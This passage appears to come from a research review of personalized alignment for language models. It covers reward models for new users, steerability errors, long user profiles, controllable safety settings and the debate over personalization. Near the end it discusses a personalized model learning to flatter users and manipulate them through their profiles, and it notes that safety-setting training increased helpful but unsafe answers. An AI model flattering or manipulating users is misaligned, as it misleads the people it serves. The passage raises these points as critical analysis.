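The list of objectives changes from one example to the next, so the model can't do well by making the same kind of edit every time. No reward model runs during training, which is entirely supervised, but GPT-4 labeled the dataset used in the test of new objectives.

MetaAligner had trained on four objectives from that dataset: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Yang and colleagues then used it to edit Llama 2 70B Chat's answers to 2,700 requests, adding six new objectives to the list, one at a time. The new objectives were specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, repetition and length. GPT-4 compared each edited answer with a reference answer.

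Adding an objective usually raised the win rate on it. For the 7-billion-parameter version of MetaAligner, the gains were 25.2 percentage points on specificity, 17.5 on readability and 14.5 on factuality. With all ten objectives in the list, this version's win rate on the six new ones averaged 48.5%, 14.25 points better than the unedited answers. The 13-billion version averaged 61.25%, while the 1.1-billion version improved little on most of the new objectives.

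Win rates were still generally higher on the four trained objectives, so describing an objective didn't fully replace training on it. New objectives could also conflict with others. When the list included fairness, the two larger versions did worse on readability and factuality.

Some of the six objectives aren't very new. Factuality is close to truthfulness, and specificity is often part of being helpful. The underlying Llama 2 models had also learned what "readable" means before MetaAligner's training, which probably explains why larger versions handled new objectives better. Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with Llama 2 70B Chat revising its own answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version of MetaAligner won on six of seven objectives. But MetaAligner had been trained on all seven, so we don't know how much the specialized training helped with new ones. Current assistants follow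 written instructions far better than Llama 2, so asking one of them to revise its answer would be a harder baseline to beat.

### New people with 30 to 300 choices each

A stranger's choices don't come with a description, so the model has to infer what they have in common. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of doing this. Almost all of them use reward models, which the researchers built on Llama 2 7B. They included:

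- one shared reward model for everybody
- a separate reward model for each person
- one reward model that reads the person's ID before the request (conditional reward modeling)
- one reward model with a learned embedding for each person and the same two-part loss as P-DPO (personalized reward modeling)
- variational preference learning (VPL), which compresses a person's choices into a hidden variable that the reward model receives
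- group preference optimization (GPO), which uses meta-learning to train a small network to predict someone's preferences from a few examples
- a language model whose prompt contains the person's three most relevant past choices.

The three datasets differ in how much their users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
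|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

How much personalization could help depended largely on how much users disagreed. On P-SOUPS, where users had opposite tastes by design, methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. On the Reddit summaries, every method performed about the same except the prompted language model, which was close to guessing on all three datasets. The similar results make sense because a model that always predicted the majority's choice would already be right for each Reddit user at least 81% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to agree with themselves more than 90% of the time, which leaves only a few points to gain.

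For people in the training data, the reward model with embeddings was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating separate reward models by up to 6%. But it only partly captured the preferences of one PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority just 33% of the time. The separate reward models worked well for that user, while the shared reward model failed.

Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on new users in PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each. GPO did much better than the alternatives, including fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's pairs, and came close to a separate reward model trained on all of a user's data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the shared model.

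GPO's result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to real people. PersonalLLM's users are reward models, or mixtures of them, so their preferences are always consistent. Thirty comparisons is also a lot to ask of a new user. GPO failed to learn the opposing preferences in P-SOUPS, even for users in the training data and with more examples.

The researchers also took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. Training on the Reddit users changed little. Training on users from the other two datasets made the model better at predicting their choices but reduced its accuracy on safety and reasoning by as much as 20%. The test measures a reward model's judgement, not how often a policy trained on the same choices would write something unsafe.

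### Why feedback per person matters

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested performance on new people using two datasets of real choices. In PRISM, the 1,287 people they kept had about six conversations each. The Reddit data had 40 people, but each labelled thousands of pairs. To imitate a service with limited feedback, they used 100 or 150 pairs from each training user and 50 from each new one. They treated half the people as new and repeated the tests with 20 random splits.

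Their own method, meta reward modeling (MRM), gives each person a weighted mixture of shared reward functions $\phi_k$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y), \qquad w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

The method starts a new person with the common weights $w_0$ and adjusts them with one gradient step on that person's choices, using the loss $\mathcal{L}_u$. Training tunes $w_0$ and the shared functions so that, after one step on some of a person's choices, the model predicts the rest well. It puts more emphasis on people whose choices are hard to predict. The main version has two shared functions, so it only has to learn two weights for each new person.

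The table shows how often each method predicted a new person's choice. Random variation between splits was usually about one point.

| Method | What it does with a new person's choices | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | Ignores them | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | Compresses them into an embedding | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
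| GPO | Reads them as examples | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Writes a description of the person | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| PAL | Mixes a few typical users | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | Fits weights on shared reward functions | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM | Adjusts weights from a learned start | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

On PRISM, the methods that take a person's history as input (VPL, GPO and SynthesizeMe) did no better than the shared reward model. Cai and colleagues report that these methods showed clear gains on Reddit, and attribute this to the larger amount of feedback per person. For new people, though, GPO led the shared model by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and VPL was slightly behind the shared model. MRM's lead of 0.7 to 1.3 points is more convincing. With input features from a newer reward model, MRM reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit, but the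 rival methods weren't given those features.

A simple calculation shows why the amount of feedback should matter. Suppose we know the population's average taste for detail. Individual tastes vary around it with variance $\tau^2$, and a single choice measures one person's taste with error variance $s^2$. After $n$ choices, the best estimate gives that person's own choices a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n + s^2/\tau^2}$$

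and gives the rest to the average. If $s^2/\tau^2$ is 20, five choices deserve a weight of 20% and fifty deserve 71%. Relying on five choices alone would give four times the squared error of assuming that the person is average. This may be why fitting individual weights from scratch worked badly on PRISM. When Cai and colleagues removed meta-learning from MRM, its accuracy for new people fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the shared model.

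The same formula explains the effect of disagreement. If people's tastes are more alike, so that $s^2/\tau^2$ is 200, even fifty choices should get a weight of only 20%. Personalizing also helps less, because the average is already a good guess for everyone.

Averages can hide poor results for some people. MRM did better than competing methods on the tenth of people with the lowest scores, but its accuracy for new PRISM users in that group was only 37.9%, worse than guessing. Chance explains part of this low score. If everyone had 15 test pairs and a true accuracy of 65%, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

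### Separating the person from the population

A personalized method can beat a shared reward model without learning anything about individuals, for example because it learns the average taste more accurately. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method that separates the two sources of improvement. It writes each person's reward as

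$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ contains the features that a pretrained reward model computes for a response, $V$ is a set of shared reward directions, $\bar w$ describes the population and $\delta_u$ describes how person $u$ departs from it. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero removes the personalization and leaves the shared part unchanged.

They applied this to PRISM and to 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. On Community Alignment, the full model was 3.0 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but removing every personal term from the full model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was no better for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each, so a shortage of feedback can't fully explain it.

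The personal terms didn't help new people either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part on 140 people, then learned only the personal term $\delta_u$ for each of the other 60, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs per person. The shared part alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Adding a personal term learned from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and terms learned from more pairs didn't beat the shared part alone.

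The method can find individual tastes when they are strong enough. On synthetic users with known tastes, predictions were about 40 points more accurate using a person's own direction than using someone else's. When the researchers planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed a weaker preference, or one that the pretrained features don't represent in a simple way.

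While running LoRe for comparison, they also found a bug in its published code. The code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%. LoRe's developers indicated in correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures.

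FSPO's accuracy of 82.8% on PRISM is hard to reconcile with these results. The shared model in that experiment scored 61.7%, similar to the 64.2% in Cai and colleagues' test, so FSPO probably didn't just have easier pairs. FSPO trains a whole language model and reads a person's choices as text, so it may recognize tastes that a weighted sum of fixed features can't capture. How researchers split the data could also matter, as it could for EXACT, because an example that shares a response with the test pair can reveal the answer. Eldagla and colleagues kept all the comparisons from one turn of a conversation together, and testing FSPO on data split that way would help explain the difference.

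### Simulated strangers and real ones

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for scarce feedback by using unlabelled responses. It first trains a personalized reward model on each person's few choices. It then estimates which unlabelled responses each person would like or dislike, adds the confident guesses to the training data, and repeats these steps. The same response can therefore count as good for Joel and bad for Marta.

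This requires scores that are comparable between requests, which Bradley-Terry doesn't guarantee. Two responses to one request might score 101 and 100, while two responses to another score 1 and 0. A single threshold would accept both responses to the first request and reject both to the second. PerSPL's training pushes the average score of each labelled pair toward zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

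The next table shows accuracy for new users. Skywork, shown here without further training, is the general reward model that supplies the features for most of the methods.

| Dataset | Skywork | Shared reward model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 82.4% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
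| Reddit, 100 pairs per training user (real users) | 64.6% | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

PerSPL was the most accurate method on every dataset, but the shared reward model is a weak baseline. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit, it did worse than Skywork did with no further training. Cai and colleagues' shared model reached 67.8% in a very similar Reddit test, which would reduce PerSPL's lead from 5.8 points to 2.3.

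Chatbot Arena is probably closest to ordinary use because it contains real people's choices between chatbot answers. Each new user supplied only 12 labelled pairs. LoRe and MRM scored within a point of the shared model. PerSPL beat the shared model by 2.9 points, but it was the only method that had the unlabelled responses, so Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the benefit of personalization from that of more data.

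The simulated users are also less new than they appear. Both simulated datasets define a user by how they weight a fixed set of scores, such as those from existing reward models or ratings for helpfulness, so a new user just weights the same scores differently. This is closer to the first row of the novelty scale than to a real person not seen in training, and it may explain why personalization helped much more on PersonalLLM than on Chatbot Arena.

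### Does the model notice which answer the person chose?

A model could also use a new user's examples without learning that user's preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models that read four of a user's past choices in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those examples, a test similar to reversing AlignXpert's histories. Only 14% of the originally correct predictions changed.

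The examples did have some effect. On one dataset with two kinds of user, including examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which earlier questions appeared in the prompt, instead of learning what the user liked. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

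Their alternative writes each choice into a small part of the model's parameters, $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

The vectors $k^+$ and $k^-$ represent the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction that the model associates with high reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update raises the scores of responses similar to the chosen one. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the update, so the update depends on which response was chosen. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the predictions that were initially correct.

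With the Qwen model, accuracy on PersonalLLM was 61.3%, compared with 58.2% for MRM and 51.1% for examples in the prompt. But only 20 of the 120 PersonalLLM test users were new, and the reported accuracy combines them with the users from training. The other two datasets had two and four types of user, and all the test users were of types seen in training. The experiment therefore shows more about how models use examples than about how well they handle new people.

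It also raises the question of whether FSPO, which puts a person's choices in its prompt, uses the labels on those choices correctly. It may, because FSPO trains a larger model on far more varied users. FSPO's results improved as Singh and colleagues added examples, which is consistent with this, but repeating the label swap with FSPO would be a more direct check.

### How varied must the training users be?

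*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies what variety of users a system needs to learn efficiently. Like LoRe and MRM, the theory assumes that everyone judges responses by the same hidden features but weights them differently. Person $i$'s reward is $\lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ contains the features of a response and $\lambda_i$ contains the person's weights. The system has to learn both the features and the weights from people's choices.

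The condition, called decision-relevant user diversity, requires the users' weights together to cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change someone's best response. Kang proves that if it holds, a simple learner loses only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. If it fails, the total losses of every learner in a broad class grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

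Write $g$ for a mistake in the features. The choices can reveal this mistake only if it changes somebody's predicted reward. The average squared change is

$$g^\top G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_i \lambda_i^\top\big]$$

We can calculate this by hand with two features, attention to cost and attention to emissions. The table shows two possible mistakes. The first is an error of one unit on emissions, and the second is one unit too high on cost and one unit too low on emissions.

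| Two training users' weights (cost, emissions) | Visible effect of misjudging emissions | Visible effect of the mixed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the two users have the same preferences, but one holds them more strongly, and their choices can't reveal one of the mistakes. Adding a thousand more users with weights in the same proportions wouldn't help. In the last two rows, the weights point in different directions, and every mistake has some visible effect. Kang proves that this kind of variety, where the users' weights span all the features, is always sufficient. It isn't always necessary, because a mistake about emissions is harmless if the available responses never differ in how they treat emissions.

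The example also suggests that the system can serve a new person unlike anyone in training if the training users' choices reveal the features that person cares about. Nobody in the last row cares only about emissions, but the two users' choices still teach the system what the emissions feature is. It could therefore serve a newcomer with weights of (0, 1) after learning those two numbers. A newcomer who cares about humour would be harder to serve, because neither user's choices reveal anything about humour. If so, training users should differ in what they care about, but they need not include someone similar to every future user.

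This goes beyond the theorem, which covers a fixed group of users who all supply choices. There is also some reason to doubt that diversity is necessary. Kang assumes that each user's best response beats the alternatives by a minimum margin under every reward function the system considers. Two reward functions that rank different responses highest for a user must then predict different choices by that user, so the user's own choices should eventually distinguish them. Under this assumption, the diversity condition seems always to hold, and Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't list it as a requirement. In the first row of the table, for instance, neither user cares about emissions, so a mistake about emissions doesn't harm them and matters only when someone like Joel arrives.

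Kang's main simulation had ten users and ten hidden features. As predicted, almost all the mistakes came early in the 400,000 rounds. But the users satisfied the diversity condition, so the simulation didn't test what happens when that condition fails.

### From predicting choices to writing answers

Most comparisons that involve new people measure how accurately reward models predict their choices between existing responses. They do not evaluate the text that a policy trained without a reward model, such as FSPO, writes for a new person.

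The limits on information should apply to methods with and without a reward model. If five of Joel's choices are too noisy to reveal his taste, removing the reward model won't make them clearer. A large language model may still need fewer choices than the reward models in these tests, because it has already learned something about which tastes tend to go together. Eldagla and colleagues found no individual signal, which is a reason to expect less from FSPO on similar data but doesn't rule out success.

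The ranking of the methods is much less likely to carry over to a policy trained on preference pairs, because MRM's advantage over GPO comes from how the two adapt a reward model, and such a policy has neither mechanism. The size of the gains doesn't translate directly either. If a service used a reward model to choose between two existing answers, raising its accuracy from 64.2% to 64.9% would give people their preferred answer seven more times in every thousand requests. A policy writes a new answer instead, which can suit Joel better than both existing ones, or be worse if the policy infers his preferences incorrectly.

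There is little direct evidence of how well these methods write answers for new people. FSPO's human study provides some, but it did not include a comparison with a model trained on pooled choices. Kang also cites *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) as finding that methods without personalization often match or beat personalized ones, both at predicting choices and in answer quality.

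A better experiment would have new participants judge three answers to each request: one from FSPO given their own past choices, one from FSPO given another participant's choices, and one from a model trained on everyone's choices. If participants liked the first two equally, FSPO would be writing generally good answers without learning much about each person.

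## What goes wrong when a model follows a stated preference?

A model can get a preference wrong even when the user states it clearly. Suppose Joel asks the model to lengthen a short note about his car. The new version is longer, but it also reads like a legal letter. A test that checked only length would count this as a success.

### Changing the wrong amount or the wrong thing

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of error separately. Miscalibration means changing a text too much or too little in the requested direction. Side effects are changes in other directions.

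They treat each text as a point whose coordinates are its scores on several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Write $a$ for the change the user requested and $b$ for the change the model made, both measured from the original text. Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \left|\,1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\right|, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{1}{\|b\|}\left\|\,b - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a\,\right\|$$

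The fraction $a \cdot b / \|a\|^2$ is the share of the requested change that the model delivered. Say Joel's note scores 0.3 for length and 0.4 for formality, and he wants a length of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for length and 0.7 for formality. The requested change is $a = (0.4, 0)$ and the actual change is $b = (0.3, 0.3)$, so the model delivered 75% of the extra length and its miscalibration is 0.25. The side-effect score is $0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71$, which is the sine of the 45-degree angle between the two changes.

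In the main test, models rewrote each of 64 texts, including news articles and passages from novels, in 32 ways. The test covered reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Chang and colleagues measured all four with fixed formulas, so errors by a judge model can't explain the results.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased with size or in newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees.

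The term "side effects" is a little misleading here, because each request named three of the four attributes. If a user asks for equal changes in three attributes and the model changes only one, the side-effect score is 0.82, even though the model changed nothing it should have left alone. Some of the high scores therefore come from requests that the model carried out unevenly.

A narrower analysis gives clearer evidence of unrequested changes. When users asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. It was also less accurate when a request went against this association. Its median steering error, the straight-line distance between the requested and actual results, was 0.535 when the request moved the two attributes in opposite directions and 0.404 when it moved them together.

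More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. Llama 3.1 8B with four attempts beat every larger model with one, but each further doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on reading difficulty and formality, requesting one change at a time. They computed the reward from the formulas, so they didn't need a learned reward model. The table gives average scores on new texts.

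| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded only for low miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded only for few side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Returning a text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1, so the original model was on average barely better than doing nothing. Training on the full steering error corrected most of the miscalibration, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Part of the rise is due to the original model copying 13% of the texts word for word, since a copy has no side effects. Without the copies, the original model's side effects averaged about 0.17, so training left them roughly unchanged.

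The trained model also received requests to change both attributes at once, which it hadn't seen in training. The difference in side effects between requests that fit the usual association and requests that went against it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap shrank mainly because the score for requests that fit the association worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for requests against it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

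### Finding the relevant preference in a long profile

Joel's request concerned one note, but an assistant he has used for years might have a profile with hundreds of statements about him, only a few of which are relevant to any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the relevant ones.

Their benchmark covers four value dimensions (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression) and four style dimensions (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth). They combined 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 user profiles. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote answers that expressed opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles. Combining the profiles with the answers gave 165,888 preference pairs. For each pair, a model had to pick the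 answer the user would prefer.

A full profile contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full profile in the prompt, the best of six models chose correctly in about 75% of cases. With only the relevant preferences in the prompt, accuracy was above 99%. A model that recognized the relevant preference half the time and guessed the rest of the time would also score 75%.

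The benchmark's design partly explains the gap. Ghate and colleagues kept only the questions and answers on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant preferences, so a score near 100% with those preferences was almost guaranteed. The 75% still shows that choosing between easily distinguished answers becomes much harder when the useful statement is one of 200. Asking the models to reason before choosing raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by five or six points when the prompt contained values, but didn't help every model.

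All six models favoured the answer that matched the user's style over the one that matched their values when the prompt didn't say which mattered more. Someone who opposes abortion and likes short answers might therefore get a short answer that supports it. The bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues gave the models four statements of each kind, so it wasn't just because the profiles had many more statements about values.

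These results are a reason to select the relevant preferences before answering instead of putting a whole profile in every prompt. One way to do this is to use attributes for similar requests, as EXACT does. But EVALUESTEER doesn't test any automatic selection method, and a method that dropped a relevant statement could do more harm than a long profile.

The six systems were reward models and judge models choosing between finished answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a policy would write its own answers. The result still matters for methods without a reward model at run time, because if a judge labels the training pairs after reading a long user profile, many of the labels DPO trains on could be wrong.

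### Making the examples agree with one another

A condition can also say too little. "Answer as someone from Jordan would" leaves almost everything to the model. Examples of that group's opinions would help, but collecting them takes human work. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, have a model produce the examples itself:

1. The program collects survey questions or pairs of responses and gives each one a random label for the group, such as "agrees" or "disagrees".
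2. It repeatedly changes labels, looking for a set in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Early in the search it sometimes accepts a worse set, to avoid getting stuck.
3. An instruction-tuned model reads the final set as examples and answers new questions for the group.

These examples require no reward model or human labels. With Llama 3.1 70B, they worked about as well as human-labelled examples. Accuracy was 71.7% against 71.2% with human-labelled ones on the opinions of 13 countries, 81.9% against 81.0% on those of American political groups, and 78.7% against 79.2% on preferences between responses. In open-ended writing, a judge model rated how well the text represented a political group, and the scores were 4.29 against 4.44 out of 5.

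To test whether coherence itself helped, Mahbub and colleagues made other sets with the same number of correct labels but changed labels at random, which made the sets less coherent. Accuracy fell by about eight points on the two opinion datasets, and on the country data it was no better than with no examples. A few wrong labels may do little harm if they are consistent with the rest, but random errors give the model contradictory evidence about what the group believes.

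The method depends on what the model already associates with a group. It gave no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and worsened results for Brazil. Four human labels on the questions where the model was least certain raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four labels were on random questions. The method worked less well with smaller models, and OLMo 3 7B did worse with the generated examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

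Coherence maximization is a promising but narrow remedy for poor fidelity. Mahbub and colleagues didn't test it on EVALUESTEER or measure side effects, and each search took four to six hours. The method also serves groups rather than individuals. In the survey tests, the correct answer was the one most of the group had given, so a method that reproduces the typical member's answers scores well even if it would misrepresent a Jordanian with unusual views.

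### Preferences about safety

Following a preference more closely isn't always better, as it would be in the cases so far. If users can describe any behaviour they like in a text field, they can also ask for weaker safeguards. A model trained to follow such text closely may comply, even if the developer meant the field only for matters such as tone and length.

Some variation in safety rules is legitimate, though. A game studio needs descriptions of fights that a general assistant might refuse to write, and a publisher in a Muslim country may want stories without alcohol. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train one model to follow written safety settings that specify what is and isn't allowed. Only authorized people, such as a studio's safety experts, may write the settings, and the model's provider reviews them and can change them. Ordinary users get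 the model with the approved settings and can't edit them.

The training method, CoSAlign, uses eight categories of risk. Each training setting allows some and forbids the rest. Every request appears with several settings, so that it is acceptable under one and not another. A judge model identifies the risks in each response, and the program adds up penalties: a small one for each allowed risk, a medium one for not answering, and a large one for each forbidden risk.

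Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for an allowed risk, 1 for a refusal and 3 for a forbidden risk. A fight scene is then preferred to a refusal if the studio's setting allows violence, and the refusal is preferred if the setting forbids it. The small penalty for allowed risks discourages the model from adding violence that the request doesn't need. The preferred response must also contain no forbidden risk. Zhang and colleagues built 122,000 preference pairs this way and used them for supervised training followed by DPO. No reward model runs during training, but the labels depend on judge models.

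The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was helpful and whether it obeyed the setting. The new settings allowed categories of risk that Zhang and colleagues had left out of training.

| Method | Familiar settings: helpful and safe | Familiar settings: helpful but unsafe | New settings: helpful and safe | New settings: helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
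| Setting in the prompt, no training | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Setting and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, supervised stage only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, with DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Supervised training alone made the model more willing to answer, including when the setting forbade it. DPO made the method safer by removing most of the forbidden answers while keeping the helpful ones.

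The full method still gave more answers that broke the rules than prompting did. On new settings, about 16% of helpful answers were unsafe both before and after training. The trained model gave nearly three times as many helpful answers, and so nearly three times as many helpful but unsafe ones. In Zhang and colleagues' main score, a helpful, safe answer cancels out an equally helpful, unsafe one. That may be reasonable for swearing in a video game, but not for instructions that could get someone killed. Dong and colleagues' tests suggest a similar problem, since training on individual users' choices made a reward model worse at judging safety.

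The new settings used the same templates as the training ones, so they were easier than rules an outsider would write. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five detailed settings written by specialists, with 200 requests. Human raters found 77% of the trained model's answers helpful and safe, and 8% helpful but unsafe. In practice, most of the method's safety would depend on the review of settings, and they didn't test how well reviewers catch dangerous settings.

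### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow people to change

The largest model developers also decide in advance whose instructions count for more. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published rules for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the developers who build products with its models, and users. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, ranks OpenAI first, then developers, then users. OpenAI says most of the Spec's guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override, within limits that neither group can change.

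Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote, sets out similar layers for the company's Claude models. It calls the businesses and developers who build on Claude "operators". In the version online in June 2026, operators could:

- change a default within Anthropic's usage policies, for example to allow violence in fiction
- restrict a default, for example to keep Claude from writing about anything unrelated to their business
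- give users more control, up to the level the operators have themselves
- take control away from users, for example by fixing the language of the answers.

Users can make further changes within the operator's limits, and by default they get somewhat less latitude than operators. Users also have some protections that operators can't remove. Other limits apply to everyone, including a ban on serious help with biological weapons.

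Under these rules, Marta could normally get her two-sentence verdict. But a garage that runs its own assistant on Claude could probably limit it to repairs, and then Joel might not get a discussion of emissions even if he clearly asked for one. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

The rules also expose a gap in the research methods. Janus reads a user's preference from the system message, but commercial products usually put the operator's instructions there. A deployed model has to take into account who wrote each part of its condition as well as what that part says, and the training data for Janus, FSPO and AlignXpert doesn't prepare a model to do this.

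### Should models learn individual preferences at all?

Gârbacea (June 2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences fails people who differ from the majority, and that someone who differs in several ways gets a model that is wrong for them in all of those ways. Gârbacea also argues that personalization respects people's right to decide what they value, and that it can help minorities without making anyone else worse off.

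EVALUESTEER gives some support to the first argument. Without a profile, the models tended to favor secular answers, and most favored long ones, so a model that ignores individual preferences isn't neutral. The claim that nobody loses is less secure, because it holds only if the model matches its answers to each person's preferences, which Eldagla and colleagues' results put in doubt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, but the people in PRISM-X rated P-DPO only slightly above ordinary DPO.

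The most serious objections concern what happens when personalization works. If Joel tends to choose answers that agree with him, a model trained on his choices may learn to flatter him. Recommendation systems already show people more of what they like, but an assistant also summarizes and interprets the news for them, so it could confirm their opinions at every step. People whose assistants suit them perfectly may have less reason to reconsider what they want, and if everyone gets a different account of events, people lose the common ground they need for public debate. Anthropic shares this concern. In its rules for Claude, it describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive and tells Claude to avoid sycophancy.

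Gârbacea acknowledges these risks and proposes "bounded personalization". Under this proposal, a system can personalize tone, length, format and technical level. Politically or emotionally sensitive subjects need safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has learned. Facts, safety information and protections for other people stay the same for everyone. Within those bounds, a system could serve people's preferences while still exposing them to a range of views. Many people also don't want to see only views they already share, and a model could learn that preference too.

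Gârbacea adds that a shared model affects people's opinions too, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a standard model doesn't influence people's views, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about manipulation. A detailed profile can reveal which arguments and emotional appeals work on a particular person, and a model that treats everyone alike doesn't have that information.

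The proposed boundary is also hard to draw. Marta's request for a short answer about cost determines what she learns, although it looks like a matter of style. A model would respect her wishes by leaving out emissions, but not by leaving out a warning that the failing gearbox could lock up on the motorway, even though the warning makes the answer longer and has nothing to do with cost.

Even when the boundary is clear, a model may not keep to it. Chang and colleagues found that a request to change one feature of a text often changed others, and Okite and colleagues found that adding a preference could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One could measure this effect directly by adding factual accuracy to Chang and colleagues' attributes and never asking the model to change it.

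Critics also worry that nobody could audit a service that behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea proposes representing preferences in a form that people can inspect. If the service stored them as written descriptions, an auditor could give the model Joel's description, ask about a disputed subject, and compare the answer with the one it gives with Marta's.
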